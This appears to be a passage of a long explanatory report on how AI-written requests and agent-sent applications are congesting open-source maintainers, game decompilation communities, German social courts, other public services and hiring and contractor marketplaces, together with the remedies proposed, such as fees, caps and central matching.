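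The number of reports kept rising anyway. In a post that Willison quotes, Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that their quality was higher than ever. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever and still couldn't get ahead of them. Of one batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg (2026) judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and the project confirmed five (11%) as security flaws, so 41 pointed to something worth fixing.

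This is the same kind of congestion that a public office can face even when every letter it receives is justified. Curl's users benefit from each fault the team fixes, but the extra work falls on a handful of people. Better AI could relieve them if it also wrote reliable fixes. Stenberg thinks AI models are still much better at finding problems than at fixing them, according to the end of Learner's article, which *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* reproduces.

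### The end of decomp.dev

AI became good enough at decompiling video games to break up the community of hobbyists who did it. Decompiling a game means rebuilding its source code from the finished product, so that programmers can run it on newer machines, modify it or look for glitches. The website decomp.dev offered these hobbyists tools and showed how much of each game they had decompiled. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site's pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced on October 15, 2026, that it was closing because "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken".

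A moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years to decompile. Encounter acknowledged that AI, with human guidance and code review, now speeds up this work considerably. But other people were taking the volunteers' unfinished code, completing it with AI and contributing almost nothing back. Some rushed to release versions that barely worked. The progress figures had once motivated people because every fraction of a percent took effort, but they lost their appeal when anyone could raise them by paying for more AI. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) reports that the site disabled its public index but will keep its records of existing projects. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that other decompilation communities have given up too.

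Encounter's account is only one person's, but it ties the closure to AI more directly than a traffic graph could. It is less clear whether people are worse off. Players and archivists can get more games sooner, though many of the new versions are poor. The volunteers lost a shared hobby, and faster decompilation does not replace it for those who enjoyed the difficulty. If AI still needs guidance from people who understand old games, somebody will have to learn those skills without a community to teach them. Volunteers may also start keeping their work private until it is finished, so that nobody else can use it to finish first.

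### Are there fewer packages?

So far there is no sign of the shortage that Koren's group predicts. Malo and colleagues counted new packages in the public registries from which programmers download them. In the Python registry, yearly growth averaged 26% before ChatGPT and 1% in the two years after its release, then recovered to 23% after coding agents arrived in February 2025. In the registry for the language Rust, growth fell from 39% to 19% and then rose to 123%. The trend also turned upward when the researchers left out packages that never got a second release, so one-off uploads don't explain it. They caution that spam, changes to the registries' rules or a growing number of developers might have contributed.

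In the model, developers may write more packages when only they use AI, but the number of published packages does not increase. The model may not account for how agents reduce the cost of publishing by writing the documentation and preparing the release. In the earlier example, the developer kept a package private because publishing it would cost 100 and earn only 45. If an agent cut that cost to 30, the developer would publish it.

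Publishing a package, however, is much easier than maintaining it for ten years. Among open-source alternatives to well-known commercial products, Malo and colleagues found a median of 4 contributors in projects started after ChatGPT's release and 167 in those started before it. The sample was small, and the older projects had had more time to attract people. Established packages have also changed less than the boom in new ones might suggest. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found signs of AI use in 687 of 3,533 active projects (19%), and ten projects accounted for 41% of the signs. These figures don't include undisclosed AI use.

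Some projects built mostly by AI still attract outside users and contributors. The Craft suite is a set of 12 free programs, modeled on products such as Photoshop and Microsoft Word, that developers and their agents assembled in 12 days in autumn 2026. Malo and colleagues counted 2,075 outsiders who reported problems or made requests, and 876 who sent pull requests. At least 61% of the changes credited an AI as co-author. According to the suite's own plans, the typical program is only half ready for real work, so the suite is not yet a substitute for the products it imitates. But its example suggests that users will still contact a project if they care about the program and deal with it directly. A package that is one of 2,000 inside an app is less likely to get such attention.

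Agents can also make small packages unnecessary by writing the few lines that a program needs. The program then no longer depends on a stranger to maintain the package. But a thousand private versions may contain the same mistake, and someone has to find and repair it in each one, whereas a repair to a shared package reaches everyone who updates. This hardly matters for a simple calculation, but few people would want to replace curl, which contains 30 years of other people's fixes.

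The number of new packages is therefore a poor measure of whether open source is in decline. Better measures would be how many established packages still get regular releases, how long reported faults stay open and how many newcomers become maintainers. If agents took over enough of the upkeep, faults would be repaired faster even with fewer people. If the model is right, small packages without company support should deteriorate first, even as their downloads rise.

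### A share of AI subscriptions

Programmers who use agents already pay for them. Rich Harris, interviewed for Learner's article, finds it remarkable that $100 or $200 a month has become a normal price for being able to write software, when the tools used to be free. Koren's group proposes that AI companies pass part of this money on to maintainers according to how often agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. The companies already measure usage in detail, and the researchers think adding an audited count of package use would be cheap.

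If an AI company set aside $5 a month from each subscription, and each subscriber's agent used 2,000 packages equally, each package would get a quarter of a cent per subscriber. With a million subscribers, that comes to $2,500 a month, enough to matter to someone who maintains a package alone. In practice, most of the money would go to the most popular packages. Tailwind would do well because its use kept growing even as its revenue collapsed, but a new package that agents do not yet recommend would get almost nothing.

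Payment by use would also tempt people to split one package into many or to run agents just to collect fees. An AI company might train its agents to write their own code instead of using packages that cost it money. A company that paid while its competitors did not would have higher costs, so the proposal depends on the companies acting together. Grants and company sponsorship avoid some of these problems, but someone has to decide which projects deserve them.

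Money would help Tailwind more than it would help curl. A maintainer with too many reports could hire a reviewer, if one with the right knowledge exists. Many reviewers with that knowledge used to start as users who read the documentation, found a fault and tried to fix it.

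## Public services under a surge of AI-written requests

Curl's maintainers can't keep up with security reports, even though most are now worth reading. Public offices face the same kind of congestion, and they can't shut out strangers as tldraw did. A German jobcenter, which pays income support, has to answer every objection to its decisions, and a court has to deal with every claim. The number of objections and claims stayed manageable partly because filing them took effort.

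Researchers call the effort of dealing with public services administrative burden. People have to find out what they are entitled to, fill in forms, collect documents, and endure the strain of explaining their troubles to one official after another. An assistant can help with all of this by explaining a rejection letter in the user's own language, drafting the objection and keeping track of the deadline. Even a modest convenience can raise demand. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites a Boston app for requesting city services that led to 33% more reports.

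Friction has therefore rationed public services, and many offices have come to depend on it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, according to Schmitz and colleagues, and some governments deliberately keep obstacles that hold claims down. *When AI floods government services* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organization TNO, describes the resulting tension between governments' duty to treat everyone equally and their plans, which assume that some people will never claim. If an office has the money and staff to serve 70 of every 100 entitled people, and assistants help 90 of them to apply, it needs 29% more of both, even though nobody has cheated. Each new applicant benefits, but the office has more work and everyone else in the queue waits longer.

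### Eighty-four suspected surges

Schmitz and colleagues searched for services where this may already be happening. Using AI models that searched the web, they listed 2,288 candidate services across 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and taxes to elections. They kept a service only if there was a specific way AI could make requests easier, evidence that requests had changed accordingly, and a public statement from the office or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. Only 84 cases from 11 countries qualified, less than 4% of the candidates.

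Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%). In the other 26, only outside sources such as news outlets or legal publications blamed it. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. That leaves 34 cases where requests became longer or more complicated without a reported rise in their number, and only eight where the number alone rose. Capping the number of requests per person would do little to help in those 34 cases.

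In 87% of the cases, a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. This may be partly because officials can often recognize a letter written by AI, while a form filled in by an agent looks like any other.

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't establish whether AI caused a surge, how much of it AI caused, or how common such surges are. Only 25 of the cases include several years of demand figures, and in some of those, demand began rising before ChatGPT came out. The researchers argue that any other explanation would require many different sources to have made independent mistakes. But the mistakes needn't be independent, because officials in different countries read similar news about AI, and an office with a backlog may prefer to blame AI rather than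 its own decisions.

The strain so far appears moderate, and Schmitz and colleagues don't expect public services to collapse. The more serious cases include objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, money claims in Britain and lawsuits over benefits in Germany. In each case, a successful request is worth money or forces the authorities to act, and fewer requests were made when they were harder to write.

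### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts settle disputes over income support, pensions, health insurance and other benefits. Claimants pay no court fees and don't need a lawyer. A lawsuit can take more than a year, so someone about to lose their home can also file an urgent application for a provisional ruling within weeks.

These courts publish unusually detailed figures. The table draws on three sources. Sozialgericht Duisburg's yearly *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) covers a large local court, Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026) covers the state of Hesse, and Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) covers North Rhine-Westphalia.

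| New cases | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duisburg, urgent applications, 2024 to 2025 | 705 | 1,080 | +53% |
| Duisburg, lawsuits, 2024 to 2025 | 8,865 | 9,770 | +10% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, lawsuits, 2024 to 2025 | 60,671 | 66,308 | +9% |
| Hesse, all cases, 2024 to 2025 | 17,067 | 20,330 | +19% |
| Hesse, all cases, first quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | 4,193 | 6,138 | +46% |

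The rest of the country saw a similar pattern. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) reports a survey by a judges' journal in which urgent applications rose by 47% in 2025 and lawsuits by 10%. The rise has since accelerated. Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026), an article on a German social policy blog, quotes figures showing that urgent applications against jobcenters rose by 125% in January to July 2026 from the same period in 2025.

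Sozialgericht Duisburg thinks its jump in urgent applications is largely due to AI, but nobody has counted the AI-written filings. People rarely label them, so courts base their estimates on experience, as Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) points out. Hessisches Landessozialgericht, by contrast, attributes the growing number of cases mainly to a weak economy and rising living costs, and says AI's main effect is to make each case more work. Even in Duisburg, one group of mostly urgent disputes, over assistants for children in daycare, arose because a regional authority had changed its policy.

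In Duisburg, lawsuits over income support rose by only 1% in 2025, from 2,530 to 2,555, while urgent applications rose by 45%, from 503 to 728. If jobcenters had simply begun to make more mistakes, lawsuits should have risen sharply too. Assistants may have been suggesting urgent applications to people who had never heard of them, or more people may have been too short of money to wait for a lawsuit to be decided.

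The courts have been this busy before. North Rhine-Westphalia had 89,384 new lawsuits in 2018, far more than in 2025. Billing disputes between hospitals and health insurers made 2018 exceptional. But even excluding health insurance cases, Hesse had 17,159 new cases in 2018, 14,269 in 2024 and 17,213 in 2025, so the rapid growth in 2025 only brought the number back to its 2018 level.

The length of the filings is newer. They often run to 20 pages or more, according to Walsroder Zeitung, and Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) mentions some of up to 300 pages in Saxony. Schmitz and colleagues found German court letters of more than 4,000. Judges have to read and check all of it, and in Hesse they regularly find invented events and references to the wrong rulings. When a judge asks for a missing detail, the answer may be another long AI text with new mistakes. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht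 complains that some claimants trust the AI's view of the law more than the court's.

Through 2025 the courts coped quite well. The average lawsuit in Duisburg took 13.65 months, down from 14.8, and urgent cases took about as long as before. In Hesse, urgent cases got faster, from 1.5 months to 1.2, while lawsuits slowed from 20 to 20.7. The change is small, but it is what you would expect if judges handled urgent applications first and left other cases waiting.

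Hesse's outlook for 2026 is worse. The courts received 6,138 cases in the first quarter, about 1,175 more than they completed in an average quarter of 2025. If both rates continued for a year, the backlog would grow from 26,254 cases to about 31,000, or from 16 months' work to 19. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, warned in an interview that the flood of urgent cases could block the courts (Rath, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

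### Were entitled people being kept out?

Judges tend to see a flood of bad paperwork, while groups that advise benefit claimants see people who are at last defending themselves. According to an expert report that Sell quotes, a quarter to a third of the objections to jobcenter decisions completed in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, as did about a third of the lawsuits. Of the successful objections, 51% succeeded because the authorities had made an error or omission, and many of these mistakes would have stood if people had not objected.

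People with good cases also seem to have stayed away in the past. The number of new social court cases per year fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to the welfare association VdK (2026), which blames long delays and a loss of trust in the courts. Lower unemployment may also have contributed. Those who want to sue struggle to find a lawyer. Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to a document from the Bundestag, the German parliament. One reason is low pay. One of the campaigners quoted by Sell complains that the state pays a lawyer €42 for advising a poor client and €102 for representing that client against an authority.

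The Sozialgericht Duisburg reports that people turn to AI because they struggle with German or can't find a lawyer. This fits Perlman's point, in the reply to Hartzog and Silbey, about people who would otherwise get no help. Something similar may be happening in the United States. Futurism reports on a study of federal courts that found the share of non-prisoner lawsuits filed without a lawyer rose from a long-term average of 11% to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. If lawyers filed as many cases as before, the number of self-filed cases rose by close to two thirds.

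Low success rates seem to support the judges, but they leave out the many cases in which authorities give in once somebody sues. In Hesse, claimants won at least in part in only 16% of the lawsuits that ended with a ruling, and in the same share of urgent cases decided by a court order. Only 22% of the lawsuits ended with a ruling. In Saxony, Medienservice Sachsen lists 1,403 lawsuits that ended in 2025 because the authorities conceded and 576 that ended in a settlement, but claimants withdrew 5,643.

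In Saxony, the success rate in lawsuits that ended with a ruling fell from 23.35% in 2024 to 21.22% in 2025. If easier writing brings in weaker claims, the rate should fall, but people probably filed many of these lawsuits before the surge began. The rate can also fall while more people get what they are owed. Suppose 1,000 people file urgent applications and 160 succeed. A year later, 2,000 people file and 200 succeed. The rate has dropped from 16% to 10%, but 40 more people have received money they were owed. The court had to process 1,000 extra applications to find them. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what those 40 people stood to lose and how much longer everyone else had to wait.

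### Information requests and planning comments

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask an agency for its documents. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for such requests because of what it described as a wave of AI-generated ones. Schmitz and colleagues classify this as a rise in the number of requests rather than their length. Even a short request that takes a minute to write, such as one for every email about a canceled contract, may take an official days of finding documents and removing personal details.

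Critics in parliament called the Australian plan undemocratic, according to a Guardian headline that Schmitz and colleagues cite. Their case against a fee is stronger than it would be for most services, because one person's request can benefit many others. When an agency releases a report on unsafe bridges, everyone who drives over them gains. A fee makes the person who asks pay for that shared benefit, as if the repair forum had charged people for asking good questions. However, organized groups have also tied up agencies with mass requests that benefit nobody.

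Cases at Australia's workplace tribunal rose by 40% between 2023–24 and 2024–25, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, an article that argues for giving governments more capacity to listen. The tribunal named generative AI as one contributing factor, but AI's share of the rise is unknown.

In Britain, an authority can refuse an information request that is vexatious or would cost too much to answer, and under the regulator's guidance, authorities consider a request's burden, motive and value rather than how it was produced, as Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* explains. Unlike a fee, a cost limit stops the most expensive requests whether the person asking is rich or poor, but it won't stop a thousand people from each sending a request that costs little to answer.

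Planning consultations are another British example in the dataset. Before a council adopts a local plan, which sets out where homes and businesses may go, it must invite comments from the public. Schmitz and colleagues report that these comments have become longer and more numerous, and that AI tools now help analyze the sentiment in large batches of them.

When a go-kart track in Sydney risked losing its lease because others wanted its car park, the operator appealed for support on social media. People sent the city 3,682 submissions, many written with help from AI. The previous record for a planning application was 800. According to RadicalxChange, the operator boasted that the submissions contained 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. That is an average of 94 words each, and one person reading 250 words a minute would finish in about 23 hours, so either the 45 days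 included other work or the operator exaggerated. The social media campaign might have broken the record even without AI.

Consultations should be easier to protect than courts. If 3,000 people make the same point in a consultation, the council can consider it once and answer them all together, because a consultation is not a vote. A court can't do that with 3,000 families who each say they have no money for food. RadicalxChange recommends software that looks for views shared by people who otherwise disagree, so that sending ten thousand copies of a letter achieves nothing. Such software, or a simple count of opinions for and against, could overlook the one resident who mentions that the proposed building site floods every spring.

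### How governments respond

Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small steps such as advice on how to use AI. The table shows how often they took stronger measures.

| Response | Cases (of 84) | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for the office | 21 (25%) | Detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil | Mistakes, and laws against automated decisions |
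| More friction | 14 (17%) | Fees, identity checks, limits per person, blocked internet addresses | Also deters people with good claims |
| Redesign | 13 (15%) | A service in South Korea for checking that case numbers are real | Large reforms take years |

The count combines all types of friction, so it doesn't show how many governments chose fees rather than identity checks or limits. Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to become the usual response because it is the fastest. Most offices can already take payments, and a fee can start during a surge. Rebuilding a service may require new laws, cooperation between several agencies and money up front.

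Germany seems to be heading the same way. In November 2026 the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-written urgent applications, and taz reported that these might include a "protective fee". *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the fee as a contribution that applicants would have to pay themselves. If it applied only to AI-written applications, courts would have to prove which ones AI had written, and at present they can only guess.

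The Hessisches Landessozialgericht argues for reconsidering whether access to the social courts should be free at all. Other German courts charge fees and give legal aid to people who can't afford them. Without a fee, the court argues, people have no reason to drop a hopeless or even absurd claim. It also expects fees to lead to better pay for lawyers, who can present a case briefly and warn clients who are bound to lose.

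However, 37% of the new cases in Hesse concern benefits for people with little money, and claimants use AI most in these cases. If legal aid covered the fee for them, the fee would do little to reduce the number of AI-written filings, and processing the requests for aid would create more work. Without legal aid, people who say the state has left them unable to pay their rent would have to pay a fee to make that case.

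With identity checks, a public service can limit how much each person sends. This helps against a single prolific sender, with or without AI. beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026) describes a man who sent more than 180,000 pages through the German courts' online mailbox, about 800 a day, until a Berlin court stopped him. A limit also helps against a group that pretends to be thousands of people. But the social courts' problem seems to come mainly from many people who each have their own dispute, and a limit per person would hardly affect them.

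Courts could also use AI themselves. Hesse's judges would like software that reduces a long filing to its essential facts and checks whether the rulings it cites exist. Automating the citation checks could save a great deal of time, since a computer can easily do this tedious work. Summaries are riskier. A claimant may mention on page 140 that their electricity has been cut off, and could lose the case if the summary leaves this out.

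Redesigning services could prevent some of the long filings. NRV (2026), a German judges' association, proposes online access with help from a person. Frankfurt's social court is already testing video calls in which a staff member writes down what the claimant wants. This takes staff time at the start but may save more later, because the judge receives a page of relevant facts instead of 20 pages of invented law. TNO suggests that people could receive some benefits without applying. The authorities would need reliable data about who qualifies, and anyone missing from the data would still have to apply.

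### Whom friction keeps out

Some economists have defended friction as a way to select the right applicants. People apply only if the expected benefit outweighs the trouble of applying, so an awkward form should discourage those with little at stake. This works if the form is about equally awkward for everyone, but illness, poor literacy or an unfamiliar language can both increase people's need for help and make it harder for them to ask. The invented example below measures the effort of applying in euros and assumes that an assistant reduces it to €5 for everyone.

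| Person | Expected gain | Cost of applying alone | Applies alone? | Applies with an assistant? | Applies with an assistant and a €30 fee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant behind on rent, writes German well | €300 | €60 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tenant has €30 |
| Tenant behind on rent, struggles with German | €300 | €400 | No | Yes | Yes, if the tenant has €30 |
| Retired official with a small complaint | €20 | €10 | Yes | Yes | No |
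| Busy parent with a small complaint | €20 | €60 | No | Yes | No |

Without the assistant, the office hears from the retired official but never from the second tenant. The assistant doubles the number of applications, and one of the two additional ones is the kind the service exists for. A €30 fee then seems to select people better than the old paperwork did, provided the tenants can afford it, because only they have enough at stake to pay. The charity Sanktionsfrei, which Sell quotes, now routinely gives claimants money to keep them from becoming homeless. For these claimants, a small fee can be a greater obstacle than a long form.

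If an office gets more requests than it can handle and changes nothing, people still face friction, because the wait grows until some give up. Delay is a poor way to select the neediest because they are often the least able to wait. Urgent court applications protect some of them, but only while the courts can decide these quickly.

A government that introduces a fee could find out whom the fee deters by counting successful claims as well as applications. If applications fall by 40% and successful claims hardly change, the fee has mostly deterred people with weak cases. If successful claims also fall by 40%, it has deterred people with strong and weak cases alike. The government would save money either way, so savings alone can't show that the fee has worked.

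## Hiring and contractor marketplaces when everyone sends an agent

An employer only has to find one good applicant, whereas a court has to deal with every claim. The effort of applying used to help employers find that person. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal that is hard to send can be informative if sending it is easier for people who have the quality the employer wants.

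Suppose a small programming job would leave the winner $100 better off, and a letter about the client's actual problem raises an applicant's chance of winning by five percentage points. The letter is then worth $5. An applicant who has done similar work can write it in a few minutes, which costs perhaps $2 in time. One who has to look up half the terms might need an hour, which costs $10, and so sends a standard letter instead. The client can't observe skill directly, but most applicants who write about the problem will be skilled, so the letter is a sign of skill as well as interest. An assistant removes the difference in cost between these applicants by cutting it to a few cents for everyone.

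### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where clients post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They used the company's internal records of about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. ChatGPT came out about halfway through this period, and in April 2023 the platform added its own tool, which writes a letter at the click of a button.

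Galdin and Silbert had a language model score letters from 0 to 18. Points for fitting the specific job counted double, and a letter lost all of those points if it was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer. The later figures in the table come from March to July 2024, except for applications per job, which cover the whole period after ChatGPT's release.

| | Before ChatGPT | Later |
|---|---|---|
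| Average score of a letter | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the platform's tool) |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a clearly better letter | $26 | $15 |
| Does a better letter predict a job done well? | Yes | No |
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |

Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading a job post and writing the cover letter, but clients could still learn something from that effort. Freelancers who spent longer wrote better letters and were more likely to earn five stars for the job. After ChatGPT, those who spent longer still did better work, but clients could no longer recognize them by their letters. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower. The letters had not all become alike, since their scores varied more than before, but clients had less reason to care about the differences.

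Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform in 2023, when only members on certain plans had the tool. Comparing members with and without access, they found that the tool made letters fit the jobs more closely, especially for people who had previously written generic ones. After the tool launched, the link between a well-fitted letter and a reply from the client weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, although some of their writers may have used ChatGPT. People who still wrote their own letters got less credit for them, which is an externality of the tool.

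Clients now gave about 22% more weight to a freelancer's record on the platform when deciding whom to contact. That favors established freelancers over newcomers, who were applying in greater numbers. In Galdin and Silbert's data, freelancers who had never been hired on the platform sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

### Strong and weak applicants

To estimate whether these changes led clients to hire less able freelancers, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market. They inferred each freelancer's ability and costs from their asking price and time spent applying, then calculated whom clients would have hired if they had learned nothing from the letters. In that scenario, clients hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

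Skilled freelancers lost out partly because they tended to have higher costs, which made it harder to compete on price. Those who were both highly skilled and expensive fared worst, with a 24% drop. Reviews and other visible characteristics did little to help because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

The total loss was much smaller, at 1%. Freelancers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market, while clients' gains rose by less than 1%. Clients got weaker freelancers but paid about 5% less, and freelancers saved the time they had spent on letters. The average loss can therefore be small even when there is a large shift from strong applicants to weak ones.

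The model describes an extreme case, since real clients still gave letters some weight in 2024. But it leaves out the extra work of reading applications, because it keeps the number of applicants fixed, while the real number per job more than doubled. Cui and colleagues found no change in pay, or in the share of jobs that clients filled or that freelancers completed, in the months after the tool's launch. This is consistent with a small total loss, although some completed jobs may have been done poorly. Cui and colleagues also warn that reviews made it easier for clients to adapt. Employers choosing among school-leavers don't have such reviews.

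*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a model to show that applicants' use of AI can increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. It may decrease them, for example, if good electricians who write badly have been losing jobs to worse electricians who write well. *Labor market signals* (2026), which draws on field experiments, found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters but did not bring them more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that recruiters gave little weight.

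### More applications, or fewer jobs?

In ordinary hiring, recruiters deal with about 291 applications per hire, compared with about 100 in early 2021 (Walker, 2026, *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*). The figures come from Ashby, a recruiting software company. Most of the rise came too early to be caused by agents that apply by themselves. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) dates the tripling to 2021–2024, and Ashby's *EMEA Recruiter Productivity* reports that the sharp increase in Europe, the Middle East and Africa came between 2022 and 2023.

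The number of applications per hire also rises when employers hire fewer people. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, says that job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). By itself, that increase would raise 100 applications per hire only to 130. Burleigh also reports that US hiring is close to a ten-year low. In *The Hire Standard*, Greenhouse reports that applications to its customers stayed flat from January to August while hires rose by 27.7%, which reduced applications per hire from 249 to 199.

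Not all employers face a flood of applications. BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* reports data from another recruiting software company, iCIMS, showing that applications fell by 10% in April 2026 and openings drew only 31 applicants on average. AI has very probably made applying easier, but these figures don't show how much of the increase since 2021 it caused.

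Recruiters have adapted to the volume. HR Dive reports that Ashby's customers are back to about seven hires per recruiter each quarter after a dip in 2022–2023. Some of the burden may have shifted to applicants. According to Walker, about 63% of US applicants have been through an interview with an AI system, and 38% have abandoned an application because of one. Only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical study, separates an employer's interest from society's because applicants bear a burden of their own when they respond to a hiring rule.

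Employers can also recruit people they already know or seek out candidates themselves. Gem's *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report* (2026) says that job boards and company marketing bring in about 90% of applications but only half of hires, and that a referred candidate is 11 times as likely to be hired as someone who simply applies. Referred candidates probably had an advantage long before AI. But if employers rely on referrals more because letters have become uninformative, people without contacts lose one way of getting hired.

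### When every customer has an agent

The same problem can arise when customers contact contractors. In March 2026, Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* described a simulated marketplace in which AI agents represent both sides. Each customer has six weights, adding up to 1, for how much they care about different qualities in a contractor. The value of a match is the weighted average of the contractor's scores on those qualities, minus the cost of searching.

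Better descriptions of what customers want lead to better matches. In an invented case with only two qualities, a customer gives punctuality a weight of 0.7 and price 0.3. Contractor A scores 0.9 for punctuality and 0.5 for price, and contractor B scores 0.6 and 0.9. A is worth 0.78 to this customer and B 0.69. But if a standard form leads the platform to weight both qualities equally, B looks better, at 0.75 to 0.70. When customers in the simulation could instead describe their wishes in their own words, a language model inferred their weights more accurately, and matches improved. Most of the benefit came from the model's reading of the text, not from asking follow-up questions.

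The experiment also compared two ways of finding a contractor. In a search, the customer messages one contractor after another. In central matching, the platform proposes a match acceptable to both sides. Central matching worked better when each message took up a lot of attention and the platform could learn what people wanted, while search worked better when their preferences were hard to express in advance.

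These gains came in a small market. When every customer had an agent that could message contractors, requests rose fivefold, the share that got a response fell from 48% to 2%, and welfare dropped by 88%. The total number of replies also fell, from 48 for every 100 original requests to 10 for the 500 that replaced them. When the researchers added prices, so that customers had to show how strongly they wanted a match, most of the lost welfare returned.

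The simulation shows that agents that help their users when few people have them can do harm when everyone has one, even if nobody misuses them. But the figure of 88% depends on assumptions about what people want, how much attention a message takes and how contractors deal with overload. Real contractors might block unwanted messages or let their own agents answer them, and customers might send fewer once replies became rare. Only data from a working marketplace could show how large the loss would be.

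An agent can also describe a person only so well. Strange Loop Canon cites a theoretical result by Annie Liang that when personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person is better than searching through any number of AI representations. An agent's small errors about each trait add up. These errors matter more when choosing a business partner than when hiring someone to fit a shelf.

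### How many agents fit

Agents can overload a shared resource even without sending messages. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed repeatedly for between one and six places, such as charging points for electric cars. In each round, every agent chose whether to try for a place or hold back, knowing how many had tried in recent rounds but not how many places there were. Agents that tried scored a point if there was room for all of them, and agents that held back scored a point if there wasn't.

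Johnson varied the number of places and whether the agents used different language models, learned from their results, or could form groups with similar agents. The simplest agents did none of these things and tried for a place at random, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. When places were scarce, these agents caused the fewest overloads. With one place, their one-in-seven chance of trying implies an overload in about 26% of rounds, compared with 91.5% for the most sophisticated agents. But with five places, trying at random would still produce an overload in about 36% of rounds, while the sophisticated agents almost never caused one.

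Group size explains most of this result. The sophisticated agents tended to split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. Three agents acting together are too many for two places but fit easily into five. The advantage switched when there were places for roughly half the agents, and the same happened with 11 and 15 agents.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the simple agents got the right odds in advance, while the others did not know the capacity, so it shows the value of that information at least as much as a danger of intelligence. The seven agents also used very small, old language models. Johnson cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game, but newer models have since replaced those too. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*,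 report that agents can also make the opposite mistake and leave places unused after more become available.

A vacancy with 60 applicants is a case of scarcity, but job seekers have less reason to hold back than Johnson's agents did. A person who doesn't apply for a job gets nothing, whereas the agents scored a point for staying away from an overloaded resource. That is how some of them won in 84% of rounds when there was only one place. But employers' capacity to assess applicants can change. If their AI could assess 60 applicants as carefully as a recruiter assesses ten, the extra applications would do little harm.

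### Fees, caps and central matching

If capacity can't keep up, a marketplace can limit messages or make them unnecessary.

| Measure | How it helps | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each application or message | People send only those they think are worth the money | People with little money, and those who need many attempts |
| Cap for each person | People choose what they want most | Those who need many attempts or don't know where they fit |
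| Cap for each job | The employer can read every application | People who apply late |
| Central matching | Hardly anyone needs to send messages | People whose abilities or wishes are hard to describe |

A cap on applications can leave each applicant with about as many readings as before. Suppose 100 people want jobs at 100 firms, and each firm has time to read 20 applications. If everyone's agent applies everywhere, each firm reads a fifth of what it receives, and each person's application is read about 20 times. If the platform allows each person only 20 applications and people spread them evenly, firms can read them all, so each person still gets 20 readings, but at firms they chose. An application also becomes a sign of interest again, because each person can send only 20.

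Freelancer.com already combines caps with fees. Cui and colleagues report that free members can apply for 6 jobs a month, while $4.99 buys 50 applications and $8.95 buys 100. They think these limits may explain why the tool did not lead to a surge in applications. Over the longer period in Galdin and Silbert's data, however, total applications rose by 80%. The average number of applications per freelancer grew by 23%, and the number of freelancers applying, which a per-person cap does not limit, grew by 46%.

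Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024), in *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, tested a cap on the number of applications each job could receive in an online labor market. Employers could lift the cap with a single click. The study found that some jobs attract far too many applicants and that a cap can help. But if the cap fills on a first-come basis, applying could become a race between agents, and someone who reads the job post carefully before applying might find it closed. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business, in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that clients on Freelancer.com already receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

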